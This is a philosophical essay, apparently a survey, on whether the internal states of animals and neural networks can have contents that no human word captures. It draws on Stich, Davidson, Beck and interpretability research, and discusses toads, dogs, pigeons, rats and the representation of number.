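# Can we say what an animal's or a neural network's internal states represent when they match no human category?

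## What does it mean to say that an internal state has a content?

In the philosophy of mind and in cognitive science, the content of an internal state is what that state represents. A belief that it is raining has the content that it is raining. Biologists and computer scientists also attribute content to states that nobody would call beliefs. They say, for example, that a burst of activity in a rat's brain represents a place in a maze, or that a pattern in an image classifier represents a dog's ear. Such explanations are useful because they connect the internal states of an animal or a machine to the things around it that its behaviour involves. But they are stated in human words, and the states of a rat or a network may not group things as those words do. Content that matches no existing human word or concept is unfamiliar content, which the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) call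 alien content in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*.

The difficulty arises even in a simple case, the common toad. When a small object moves across a toad's field of view, certain cells fire in the optic tectum, a visual region of the midbrain, and the toad turns and snaps. The cells respond best to an object that is longer in its direction of travel, as a crawling worm is, and a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise also sets them off. What does the firing stand for? It might be a worm, prey in general, food, anything small that moves along its own long axis, a patch sliding over the retina, or something closer to an instruction to snap there. All of these fit what happens when a toad catches a worm, but they differ on whether snapping at the cardboard is a mistake. It is a mistake if the firing stands for a worm, but not if it stands for a small elongated moving thing. Every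 candidate may also be slightly wrong, because English may lack the toad's category. Researchers have studied the frog's very similar cells for decades, and *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still debate about what those cells represent.

### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

The physical state that carries a content is called its vehicle. Examples are the firing of the toad's cell and the ink on a letter. One content can have many vehicles, as when two people say the same thing in different languages. A scientist can know exactly where a cell is and how fast it fires without knowing the content its firing carries.

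A state with a content has a correctness condition, which is how the world must be for the state to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The vehicle is a state of the person's brain, the target is the paper, which is what the state is applied to on this occasion, and the content is *cat*. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between target and content. Many philosophers hold that a state that could not misrepresent would not represent at all, because nothing would make a state a representation of cats in particular if it could not be applied wrongly.

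Correlation alone does not allow for this kind of mistake. Smoke is good evidence of fire but, as *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) points out, it does not represent fire. If someone runs for the exit because of smoke from a stage machine, the mistake of thinking there is a fire belongs to that person and not to the smoke.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the difficulty with a brain state that dogs normally cause. The light reflected by a dog and the image on the retina also cause the state, so correlation gives no reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than either of them. Suppose that a horse also causes the state one dark evening. Strictly speaking, the state now correlates with dogs or horses in poor light, and if that is its content, it represented the horse correctly. Any error can be made to count as correct in this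 way, by widening the category to include it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement).

Baker and colleagues make the point with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responded in exactly the same way to things that merely look like faces, such as electrical outlets. Based on correlation alone, it would represent "face or face-like object", and would do so without error. Responding to an outlet would be a mistake only if we also assumed, for instance, that the region's job is to pick out other people.

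Researchers differ in what they require beyond correlation before they say that a state represents something. Baker and colleagues find that some require only that the state carry information about something, and by that standard a person's heart rate represents excitement. Others also require that the information matter to the system's goals and be in a format that another part of the system could read. The most demanding want proof that the system uses the state, which an experimenter can get by altering the state and observing the effect on behaviour. Requiring use rules out many correlations that play no part in behaviour, but it does not identify a single content. The frog's cells help to produce the snap, and "worm", "food" and "small moving thing" would each explain why that is useful to a frog. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to settle such cases by making content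 depend on what the state, or the system using it, was selected to do, whether by natural selection or a similar process.

### States that nobody designed

The vehicles in an artificial neural network are at least easy to inspect. The network consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the output to other units. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The network's inputs might be the brightness of pixels, and its outputs the name of an object or the speeds of a robot's wheels. What the network does depends on its weights, which can be set in two main ways.

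In training, a program runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process, often millions of times. Simulated evolution doesn't require a desired output for each example. A program creates a population of networks with random weights, lets each one steer a robot or simulated agent, and scores its performance. It discards the networks that score poorly and copies the good ones with small random changes to their weights. After many generations, some of the networks may steer competently. A network produced this way is called an evolved neural controller.

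Neither procedure specifies what the units in the middle should represent. A programmer who names a variable "temperature" has decided what it stands for, but nobody makes that decision for a unit inside a trained or evolved network. Landau and Keren describe the usual picture of an image classifier, in which early layers detect edges and later ones respond to parts of objects. Researchers supply this interpretation afterwards, and it faces the same problem as the toad case, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as the question of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

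### Same members, different rule

Researchers with a complete record of everything that had ever set a state off still might not know its content, because two different categories can both fit every case so far and differ on the next one.

The extension of a category is the set of things it applies to. Its intension is the rule that determines what it applies to in every possible situation. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, uses the standard example of "member of a species that has evolved hearts" and "member of a species that has evolved kidneys". Every species that has evolved one has also evolved the other, so the two categories have the same extension. Their intensions differ because a member of a species that had evolved hearts but not kidneys would belong only to the first category.

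Suppose a network has a unit that switches on for every animal with a heart in its training data and stays off for everything else. If all those animals also have kidneys, and nothing else in the data does, the data don't favour hearts over kidneys. Researchers could test the unit on a made-up picture of an animal with a heart but no kidneys, which would give some evidence but not settle the question. If the unit stays off, someone can still maintain that it stands for hearts and has made a mistake. If it switches on, other pairs of categories will agree on every case so far, including this one, and differ on some other case. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing an intension is, as Allen says, and W. V. Quine wanted to do without intensions. Whichever view is right, researchers face the practical problem that a label that fits every case they have checked may fail on the next.

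### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that the toad's firing "doesn't really mean anything we could put a name to" might be giving an answer to any of these:

- Does the state have a definite content?
- Can people find out what the content is?
- Can people express it?

Indeterminacy is the usual term for cases where several candidate contents remain. There may be no fact about which one is correct, or there may be a fact but too little evidence to establish it. These are different claims, though in both cases the researcher has no way to choose among the candidates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, some critics read the philosopher Donald Davidson as moving from one to the other, by arguing that a dog has no thoughts because nobody can verify exactly what it thinks. Davidson denied that he argued this way, but the critics are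 right that it would be a bad argument.

Finding out what an internal state represents is also a different problem from expressing it in words. The word "squirrel" carries associations for people, such as kinship with rats, that a dog presumably lacks, and several philosophers have concluded that human words are unsuited to describing what a dog believes about squirrels. Allen replies that researchers could describe the dog's belief, perhaps at some length, by carefully comparing what dogs and people can discriminate and cancelling the unwanted associations one by one. His reply concerns expression, and it assumes that experiments can settle what the dog discriminates. Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, argues that we can't, because of limits in principle.

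A state's content can be indefinite and still be easy to express. Suppose the facts about toads don't settle whether a toad's internal state represents "worm" or "food", but do rule out everything else. We can then describe the situation completely by saying just that.

Knowing where a state is and what it does answers none of the three questions. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate identifying a state in a large language model from interpreting it. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that recurs across many prompts, give it a serial number, strengthen it and correctly predict how the output will change, and still be unable to say what distinction it marks. The serial number identifies the vehicle but not its content. Pierucci and colleagues present this as a possibility worth a research programme. They also suspect that current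 methods would tend to miss such states, since most start from a human label and search for a match. Some definitions also exclude these states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, so an inventory of a network's features in this sense will contain only familiar contents, whatever else the network may represent.

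### Ways of matching no human category

Some failures to match a human category are much more serious than others. Cappelen and Dever imagine a case that covers most of the range. Average lifespans are falling in a community and nobody can work out why. Investigators feed medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity and GPS records of traffic into a data-mining system. The system isolates a crucial factor and flags certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it.

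The factor may be a disease that nobody had detected. In that case only a word is missing, and a short definition will do until someone coins one. Languages often differ in this way. Russian speakers have to distinguish lighter from darker blue, as Pierucci and colleagues mention, while English speakers use an adjective when they need the distinction.

Or perhaps no one can define the category, but investigators who study enough of the flagged instances learn to recognise new ones, and their judgements agree with the system's output. They can then use the category and teach it to others by pointing to examples.

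The problem is worse if they can collect as many instances as they like but never see what the patients, the birds and the weather have in common. They can then list members of the extension but don't know the intension, so they have to run the system again to learn whether next year's flock belongs. Cappelen and Dever suggest that some human category might still come close enough to be useful.

A counting argument suggests that lists of members can specify more categories than principles can. Pierucci and colleagues note that if a network has N possible internal states, there are 2^N ways of dividing them into members and non-members of a category. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 states between them, which gives 2^1,024, or about 10^308, possible categories. There are only about 10^143 strings of a hundred letters and spaces, so nearly all of these categories have no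 description that short, although a list could in principle specify any of them. If activity varies continuously, there are more categories than finite descriptions of any length. But Pierucci and colleagues stress that almost all of these categories are arbitrary groupings that no network would have any use for. Only experiments can show whether a real network relies on a category that has no short description.

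With the data-mining system, investigators at least know that they are dealing with a category, something that applies to some things and not to others. In Cappelen and Dever's other example, they cannot assume even that. The designers of a map-making system let it revise its own methods. It adopts projections that people find less and less natural and represents spatial relations in a non-Euclidean geometry. It also combines spatial, temporal and political relations in one layout, with symbols that have to be read all at once. Eventually people cannot read the maps, or even recognise them as maps. Such a representation has no subject and predicate that a translator could translate separately.

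People read road maps easily even though maps are unlike sentences, but we don't know the conventions of the maps in this example. That also makes it harder to be sure that they have a content at all, because evidence of their accuracy would have to come from what the system, or someone using its output, can do with them. Both examples are thought experiments, so they establish at most a possibility. Even a familiar form doesn't guarantee a familiar content. Cappelen and Dever argue that when a system prints the sentence "Lucie is high risk", it takes a further and controversial argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

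## Why do ordinary belief reports fit animals badly?

People describe a dog's beliefs the way they describe each other's. They say the dog thinks that its owner is home or that there is food in the bag, and such reports usually let them predict what the dog will do. But the reports have to be given in English, and words like "bone" and "squirrel" have human associations. In two arguments from around 1980, this is more than a matter of imprecise wording. One concludes that the question of whether animals have beliefs has no answer, and the other that a creature without language has no beliefs.

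### Fido and the meaty bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, begins with the case for saying that they do. Everyday psychology explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, and identifies both by their causes and effects. Perception and inference produce beliefs, deprivation produces many desires, and beliefs and desires together produce action. A man who wants a beer and saw his wife put some in the refrigerator goes to the refrigerator. In the same way, a dog that wants food and believes there is a bone in the next room goes there. Given how much the two species share, Stich thinks it would be remarkable if a theory could explain the dog's behaviour without beliefs and desires but could not be adapted to explain the man's. On this argument, if people have beliefs, dogs do too.

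The case against starts from a dog called Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and goes out to dig at the spot. It runs like this:

1. If a belief explains the digging, it is presumably the belief that there is a meaty bone buried in the yard.
2. Fido can have that belief only if he has the concept of a bone.
3. Having the concept takes more than recognising typical bones. Fido has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear. He can't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him.
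4. We would not credit a person who was this ignorant about bones, and who could never learn better, with a belief about a bone. So we should not credit Fido with one.
5. The same reasoning applies to meat, yards and burying, and to just about any other belief we might try. We therefore cannot say what Fido believes, and so we cannot use his beliefs to explain what he does.

Steps 3 and 4 rest on a general principle about how people assign content. We are comfortable saying what someone believes only if we can assume they have a broad network of related beliefs that is largely isomorphic with ours, meaning that their beliefs match ours one to one and are connected in the same way. The principle applies to people too, so we couldn't state someone's beliefs if their picture of the world differed enough from ours.

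Stich does not conclude that dogs have no beliefs. That would follow only if every belief had to have a content that we could state. But Stich thinks this requirement is absurd, because it would mean that a scientist of the distant future, explaining the accepted theory of the day to students, expressed no beliefs if the theory was strange enough to us.

Stich himself concludes that the question of whether Fido has beliefs is moot. The ordinary concept of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content that we can express. Among the people we usually talk about, the two go together, so we have never had to decide which is essential. Fido's states have the role but no content that we can express. If we count them as beliefs anyway, we cannot call them true or false, and it is then hard to make sense of calling his inferences rational. If we refuse, we draw the line between beliefs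 and other states according to how much a creature resembles us, which no serious science of behaviour would do. The ordinary concept gives us no basis for choosing between these options. Stich says explicitly that more information about animal psychology would not help. Two people could agree on every fact about Fido and still have no way to settle whether he has beliefs. He adds that if psychologists revised the concept for scientific use, content would be one of the first things they dropped.

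### Saying what the belief is about, but not how the dog thinks of it

David Armstrong had proposed a solution in his 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, based on the difference between two kinds of report. Suppose Ann thinks her new neighbour, who is the mayor, is a plumber. We can correctly say that Ann believes the mayor to be a plumber if we use "the mayor" only to identify the person her belief is about. This is a de re report. A de dicto report is also meant to capture how the believer thinks of the thing, so "Ann believes that the mayor is a plumber" is false as a de dicto report, because she doesn't know he is the mayor.

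Armstrong suggested that all our reports about animals are of the looser kind. When we say that a dog believes his master is at the door, we mean that the dog has some way of thinking of the person we call his master, some way of thinking of the door, and some concept that applies to much the same pairs of things as our word "at". We don't yet know the exact content of the dog's belief, and animal psychologists may take generations to find it.

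The first of Stich's two objections is that English has no such construction. De re reports let us swap one name for another name of the same thing, but Armstrong also needs to swap the predicates. Suppose the people who will audit Jones's class happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity, and Jones believes that the department chairman will audit the class. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born. Stich grants that this objection is superficial, because Armstrong could introduce a new verb that allows both swaps.

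The second objection is harder to meet. The new verb would still presuppose that some unknown de dicto sentence states the dog's belief correctly, and Stich argues that research could never find that sentence. Suppose psychologists discovered the complete list of properties, such as shape, hardness and surface chemistry, so that Fido treats an object as a bone when and only when it has all of them. They still couldn't say that he believes there is a bone in front of him. It would be even worse to say that he believes there is an object with such and such organic molecules on its surface, since only someone who knew some chemistry could believe that.

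The imagined list covers possible objects as well as actual ones, so it would give the researchers a rule for every case. Stich would still not count this as the content of Fido's belief, because he wants a sentence that expresses the matter as Fido himself thinks of it. We might be unable to find such a sentence even if we knew everything that Fido can discriminate.

But the list has another shortcoming, which Stich does not press. It includes everything that triggers Fido's response, even plastic bones, so it runs into the disjunction problem. The researchers would know exactly which objects Fido responds to, but not whether he is making a mistake when he responds to a plastic bone.

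De re reports also leave out how the animal recognises an object, which matters for explaining its behaviour. Suppose Fido's owner comes home in a motorcycle helmet and Fido barks at him as he would at a burglar. We can correctly say that Fido believes his owner to be an intruder. But to have predicted the barking, we would have had to know whether Fido recognises his owner by face, smell or walk. A de re report specifies which object the animal is dealing with. This is often enough, but it doesn't help when the animal misidentifies the object.

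### Barking up the oak

Davidson's essay "Rational Animals" (1982) starts from a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm holds that an onlooker who says "he thinks that the cat went up that oak tree" would almost surely be right.

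When a dog chases a cat and then barks up an oak, we might say the dog believes that the cat went up the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree nearby. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. The question makes sense for a person, who may believe that the cat went up the oak without knowing the oak's age. Normally, replacing one description of a thing with another can turn a true belief report into a false one. If we can't make sense of such differences when we talk about what a dog "believes", Davidson doubts that we are attributing a belief at all.

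Someone who thinks the dog has a belief can reply with a de re report, which says that the dog believes something about that tree, however he thinks of it. Davidson next argues against this reply. He holds that a creature must have beliefs, desires and intentions together or not at all, and that having one belief requires having many others. As Couto (2022) explains the argument, a creature with a belief about a tree must also have many other beliefs about trees, such as that they have leaves and take up water through their roots, though no particular one is required. Without many such beliefs, we have no reason to say that the belief is about a tree rather than something else, and without speech we can't tell whether the dog has them.

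Davidson's last argument is that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. He holds that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, and so must grasp the difference between what it believes and what is true. His example in "Rational Animals" is surprise. Someone who reaches into a pocket for a coin and finds nothing is aware of having believed something false, which Davidson distinguishes from merely being startled. He then argues that a creature can come to grasp this difference only by comparing its own responses to things with another creature's, and that this requires language. He concludes that a creature without language has no concept of belief and therefore no beliefs.

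Davidson calls the arrangement of two creatures and a shared object "triangulation", and also uses it to explain how thoughts get their content. Correlation alone does not single out the cat among the many causes of the dog's state of mind. But when a teacher and a learner both respond to a cat and to each other's responses, the cat is the cause they share. Without such sharing, Davidson writes in a passage Couto quotes, there would be "no grounds for selecting one cause rather than another".

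Davidson's case against animal belief depends mainly on the claim that belief requires the concept of belief. The example of the oldest tree shows at most that a dog's behaviour is poor evidence for fine distinctions between thoughts. The argument from the network sets no minimum number of beliefs, so a dog with a few hundred might qualify. Davidson wrote that considerations of this kind "point in the direction of language" without demonstrating that thought needs it, and Couto agrees that neither argument is conclusive by itself. The argument from the concept of belief would exclude every animal without language, but its final step is weak. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that language is the only way to acquire the contrast between belief and truth, though he had no idea how else a creature could acquire it.

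*Davidson on Believers*, a critique that draws on developmental and comparative psychology, also objects that Davidson's argument uses the phrase "concept of belief" ambiguously. The phrase can mean something demanding, such as understanding that other creatures have beliefs and that these may be false. It is doubtful that every believer needs the concept in this sense. Three-year-olds usually fail when experimenters ask them where a person with a false belief will look for a toy, yet hardly anyone would deny that three-year-olds have beliefs. In a much weaker sense, having the concept requires only noticing that things are not as expected, and it is doubtful that this requires language. According to the critique, the premises can all be true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid. The section *Davidson's Master Argument* adds that triangulation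 does not require the demanding concept.

Couto discusses young vervet monkeys, which often give an alarm call for the wrong thing. On one interpretation, adults correct them and the young improve, which might suggest that they grasp error. Davidson did not think that this kind of correction shows any such grasp. He wrote that toilet training a dog "is like fixing a bathtub so it will not overflow". He is right that training can change what an animal does without teaching it that it was wrong. But if only speech could count as evidence that an animal grasps error, field research on monkeys could not bear on the question.

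### Did Davidson deny that animals think?

Couto argues that most readers attribute too strong a claim to Davidson, and that he doubts only that we could ever confirm that a speechless animal thinks. Saying that Fido believes his owner is home may predict Fido's behaviour well, but saying that a heat-seeking missile believes there is an aircraft ahead may predict the missile's behaviour just as well. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that either literally has the belief. When discussing monkeys' danger cries, Davidson remarked that he was not arguing that the monkeys lacked beliefs. If Couto is right, Davidson denies that people can find out what an animal thinks but leaves open whether it thinks anything definite.

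The texts don't all support this reading. In a footnote to "Rational Animals" that Couto cites, Davidson writes that only people have anything enough like a language "to justify attributing propositional thoughts to them", which does sound like a remark about our evidence. But just before this, in the same footnote, he says he has argued, in this essay and in earlier talks, that only creatures with a language can think, which is a claim about the creatures themselves. The milder reading seems to fit what he believed he had proved better than what he set out to prove.

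Couto raises a difficulty for the argument that we should doubt dogs think because we can interpret them in more than one way. Interpreting people leaves alternatives open too, so the same reasoning should make us doubt that people think. In an example of Davidson's, a person pulling on both ends of a string may want to find out which of her arms will win, or may want to break the string. Asking her helps, but on Davidson's own view some indeterminacy remains even after we have asked every question.

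Couto answers that for Davidson "mental" and "physical" are two ways of describing the same events, so beliefs are not objects in a dog's head that we fail to detect. Language entitles us to use the mental description. Couto allows that some will find this unconvincing, and it does seem to give up the milder reading, because if there is no further fact about what goes on in the dog, it is unclear what we are unable to confirm.

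### How exact does a report have to be?

Stich and Davidson both assume a high standard for saying what someone believes. Colin Allen challenged that standard in "Mental Content" (1992), a reply to Stich and Daniel Dennett, who had each argued that nobody can specify contents precisely enough for scientific explanation. Allen argued that doing so is difficult but not impossible. How precise we need to be depends on what we are trying to explain. "He thinks the bone is by the fence" explains why Fido digs by the fence rather than by the gate. To explain why he would be just as happy to dig up a plastic bone, we need to know more about what he counts as a bone.

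In "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000), Hans-Johann Glock accepts that belief reports fit animals badly and attributes this to the language of the reports. He argues that animals can have simple thoughts, though the words we use to report them have conceptual connections that go beyond anything in the animal's behaviour. The report therefore implies too much, but this doesn't show that the animal has no thought to report. On this view, step 5 of Stich's argument goes too far, because we can say something about what Fido believes if we add that he has no view about skeletons.

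Newen and Starzak (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, object instead that the argument rests on an over-intellectualised account of human belief, which animals then fail to meet. In their example, little Davy comes home in tears from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy finds the new Mexican teacher too strict. The report explains the tears even though Davy has no idea that the teacher is Mexican. No two people have identical networks of belief, either. We explain what people did two thousand years ago by their beliefs, although they lacked countless background beliefs of ours. Stich could reply that he asked only for largely similar networks. Newen and Starzak anticipate this and object that he assumes we know how much similarity is enough.

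They also point out that coarse and unspoken beliefs guide much of what people do, and that people can't state these exactly either. Here they draw on Beck, who argues that words fail because of the form such representations take, not because we know too little about the animal.

They also reply that we can have good evidence that an animal has beliefs before we know what any of them are. When an ant detects the smell of oleic acid on a dead nestmate, it carries the body out of the nest, so anyone who knows that the ant has registered the smell knows more or less what it will do next. Knowing a single belief doesn't let us predict behavior in this way, since someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. The ability to learn isn't enough to show that an animal has beliefs. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to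 lure predators away from its nest, and it can learn which people are harmless, but this learning only changes when it puts on the same display.

Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists four criteria. An animal with beliefs has information about the world that does not simply trigger an automatic reaction. It can combine the same information with different motives and so behave differently, for instance by eating food or hiding it. The information has an internal structure, so the animal can process its parts separately. The animal can also recombine those parts in new ways.

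One experiment that Newen and Starzak rely on, by Jonathan Crystal, tested rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats learned that if they found ordinary food in one particular arm in the morning, there would be chocolate in arm seven at midday, which required them to connect a kind of food with a place and a time. In related work, rats could also treat one maze as two separate problems, each with three arms that mattered. Newen and Starzak consider whether this might be a mere routine, like a habit of turning left. Some rats do navigate by rigid procedures, but others use landmarks and rely on a different part of the brain. Rats in the maze also easily reorganise what they have learned, which suggests more than a routine.

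The result is good evidence that the rat's information has parts, but weaker evidence about what those parts represent, because "chocolate" and "midday" are the experimenters' labels. The part about time might represent the time of day or the hours since the morning visit. Either would send the rat to arm seven unless an experimenter varied one without the other.

In Nicola Clayton's work with scrub jays, as Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes it, the birds hide worms and peanuts. When hungry, they first go back for the worms, which they prefer, but once enough time has passed for the worms to become inedible, they go to the peanuts instead. So the birds link what they hid with how long ago they hid it. It is less clear whether they believe that the worms have *spoiled*, as Starzak puts it, because a bird that had learned only that old worms are not worth fetching would do the same.

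Newen and Starzak propose that we understand every belief report relative to the abilities of the group in question, without claiming that the report captures exact contents. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't suppose that she could define "uncle", but the report still explains why she starts painting him a picture. This is a good answer to much of what Stich says, though not quite to step 4, which concerned someone who could *never* learn better. The method starts from a human concept and takes away what the child or the rat lacks, which is possible where the animal's category overlaps with one of ours. If an animal grouped things in ways that cut across all our categories, we would have no word to start from. Davidson argued elsewhere that we could not make sense of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts, but a single odd category in an otherwise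 familiar animal would be a much smaller departure from our own concepts.

### What does a pigeon learn from pictures of trees?

Experiments can test directly how animals sort things, which might seem to avoid ordinary language. In 1976, Richard Herrnstein and colleagues rewarded pigeons for pecking when a photograph had a tree in it, and the birds went on to respond correctly to photographs they had never seen. It is natural to say that the pigeons had a concept of a tree.

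Chater and Heyes (1994), in *Animal Concepts*, reject this description. They object that nobody has explained what a concept is in a way that separates it from natural language, so it is unclear what the claim about pigeons means. They don't argue that concepts are too sophisticated for pigeons. *Conceptos Animales* (Aguilera, 2011) describes how they examine three psychological theories of concepts. According to the definitional theory, a concept encodes necessary and sufficient conditions, as "bachelor" might consist of "unmarried", "adult" and "man". Chater and Heyes take this theory to be about how words relate to a supposed language of thought, so they see no way to extend it to animals.

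On the exemplar theory, a concept is a set of remembered instances, and we count something as a dog if it is similar enough to the dogs we remember. Comparative psychology has a similar idea in stimulus generalisation, the tendency to respond to a new thing in the way that earned a reward with similar things. But in stimulus generalisation, only the shared response or reward groups the remembered instances. That doesn't explain how the same animal can count as a dog, a mammal and a living thing at once, or how someone can infer that it is a mammal from the fact that it is a dog.

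The prototype theory holds that a concept records the features that members of a category tend to have. A version of this theory can be stated without words, but Chater and Heyes object that no test could distinguish a prototype in an animal from stimulus generalisation, which involves no concept.

Aguilera replies that they wavered between two arguments. The first is that concepts by their nature require language, which they needed a careful analysis to show. The second is only that current theories tie concepts to language. Someone may produce a better theory, so this argument doesn't establish whether pigeons have concepts. Aguilera would first ask what role concepts play in thinking, for instance in inference, and then look for animals in which something plays that role.

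The opposite risk is to attribute concepts too easily. In *Animal concepts*, Allen (1998) asks whether, on an account by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, classical conditioning, the kind of learning by which a dog comes to salivate at a bell, would already entail having simple concepts. Allen also asks what empirical content there is in saying that a concept's meaning can stay the same when the animal's dispositions change. If it can, a record of how a pigeon sorts photographs can't by itself establish what the pigeon's concept is a concept of.

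Even if Aguilera is right that animals may have concepts, researchers still have to discover which ones, as Chater and Heyes observe. Psychologists who study human concepts usually take them from the words of a language and investigate how people store and use them. In the pigeon experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues chose their photographs according to whether they showed a tree. The pigeons' success therefore shows that whatever they were responding to agreed well with "tree" on those photographs. Their mistakes are a better guide to where it differs.

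## Could an animal's thought be definite and still impossible to put into words?

A dog might think something definite that English cannot express. For Stich and Davidson, the difficulty of capturing a dog's state of mind in English sentences raised doubts about whether dogs have beliefs at all. Beck (2013), in *Why we can't say what animals think*, accepts two claims that seem to conflict: animals have internal representations with determinate contents, which help cause what they do, and we cannot at present say precisely what those contents are. He calls the second claim "Indeterminacy", meaning that we lack the words for these contents, even though the contents themselves are definite.

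Beck uses "saying what an animal thinks" to mean finding a word, a phrase or a few phrases with the same content as the animal's representation. People can often do this for each other. *Expresar en palabras el pensamiento animal* (Crelier, 2020) gives Beck's example of two people watching snow fall outside a window, each of whom can be fairly sure that the other is thinking that it is snowing. Beck finds no equally clear case in animals.

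Describing the animal's thought in more general words doesn't help much. Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, tries replacing "bone" with "food" to describe what a dog is thinking as it digs up a bone. "Food" still implies knowledge that a dog lacks, as "bone" did for Fido, and it is also too broad, because the dog prefers bones to vegetables or noodles.

### Too little time, no speech, or strange contents?

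Beck considers four explanations for our failure to state exactly what animals think, and rejects three. The most hopeful is that researchers have not had enough time. Beck replies that forty years of experiments have taught us a great deal about animal cognition but have brought us no closer to sentences that state exactly what animals think. Crelier's account of the research suggests that this lack of progress is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone was trying to find such sentences. Finding the sentence that captures a jay's thought is not the main aim of any paper on memory in jays, and psychologists who study people don't list such sentences either.

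Beck's 2019 essay offers better evidence from the case of Sarah, a chimpanzee, because researchers were arguing about exactly which concepts she had. When Sarah saw a person struggling to reach some bananas, she chose a stick over a key as the solution. When the person was stuck in a cage, she chose the key. The researchers who tested her concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Others immediately objected that these human concepts didn't capture her point of view, and Beck reports that hundreds of further studies have not ended the disagreement.

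A second explanation is that animals can't tell us what they think. Beck agrees that speech would be convenient, but points out that we can often do without it. To find out whether someone prefers pears to apples, we can ask, or we can offer both fruits many times and see which they take. Teaching Sarah a simple language didn't settle the matter either, because researchers then had to work out what she meant by its words. The fruit test requires us to think of pears and apples beforehand, so it helps less if an animal divides up fruit in a way that has never occurred to us.

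The third explanation is that the contents of animals' thoughts are unfamiliar to us. Beck replies that people learn unfamiliar contents all the time. A physics student who has never heard of an inertial frame can learn what it is, and a scholar can come to understand what Aristotle meant by *eudaimonia*, which translators render as "happiness" or "flourishing". If animals' contents were merely unfamiliar, decades of careful study should have taught us what they are.

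Beck also doubts that the contents of animals' thoughts are unfamiliar to us. The psychologist Susan Carey has gathered evidence that people are born with several specialised systems for representing such things as solid objects, agents and agents' goals. Other species share much of this "core cognition", as she calls it. Beck concludes that animals' contents are largely ones that we have too, and he accepts the fourth explanation instead.

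### Thoughts that are not built like sentences

A representation's format is how it encodes information, including its smallest units and how they combine. The height of the column in a thermometer and the written words "twenty-one degrees" can carry the same information in different formats. Beck argues that we can't put animals' thoughts into words because those thoughts have a format unlike that of language.

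He explains why this matters with an example based on Quine's work on translation. Suppose you know no German and hear someone say "Schnee ist weiss" while her friends nod. You learn that they accept the sentence, but it could mean any of countless true things. You then find that they accept "Schnee ist kalt" and "Milch ist weiss" but reject "Schnee ist rot". Seeing the same words in different sentences helps you narrow down what each word can mean. We translate sentences largely by translating their words. If an animal's thought has no parts that correspond to words, we have no parts to match with words of our own.

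The way animals represent quantity is an example. Many animals can tell which of two groups is larger without counting. Their accuracy depends mainly on the ratio between the numbers, not on the difference. They find two against four easier than eight against ten, though both pairs differ by two, and about as easy as four against eight.

A common model accounts for this rule. An animal that perceives *n* things goes into an internal state whose strength is *n* on average, in suitable units, but varies from one occasion to the next. The standard deviation, which measures the spread, is *w* × *n*, where *w* is a constant for the animal. When it compares two groups, the animal picks the one that produced the stronger state. The probability that it picks correctly is

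Φ( |*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*w* √(*n*₁² + *n*₂²)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. Doubling both numbers doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the result stays the same. If *w* is 0.2, the animal is right about 99% of the time with two against four, or four against eight, but only about 78% of the time with eight against ten.

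In 1983, Warren Meck and Russell Church tested how rats judge number. They rewarded the rats for pressing a left-hand lever after two bursts of noise over two seconds, and a right-hand lever after eight bursts over eight seconds. The rats could have relied on either time or number, so Meck and Church then kept the signal at four seconds and varied only the number of bursts. The rats chose by number, switching from the left lever to the right at around four bursts. Four is halfway between two and eight by ratio, since it is twice two and half of eight, whereas the halfway point by subtraction is five.

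None of the obvious phrases fits what a rat represents when it has heard eight bursts. "Eight" is too exact. Someone who thinks there were eight bursts thinks there were not seven or nine, but the rat's states after seven, eight and nine bursts overlap heavily in strength. "About eight" doesn't fit because a person who thinks it has to think of the number eight and then allow some leeway, and the rat's state has no part that stands for exactly eight and no other part that adds leeway. "Between six and eleven" is worse because it brings in two exact numbers. Reporting the measured strength of the state would describe the vehicle rather than what it represents.

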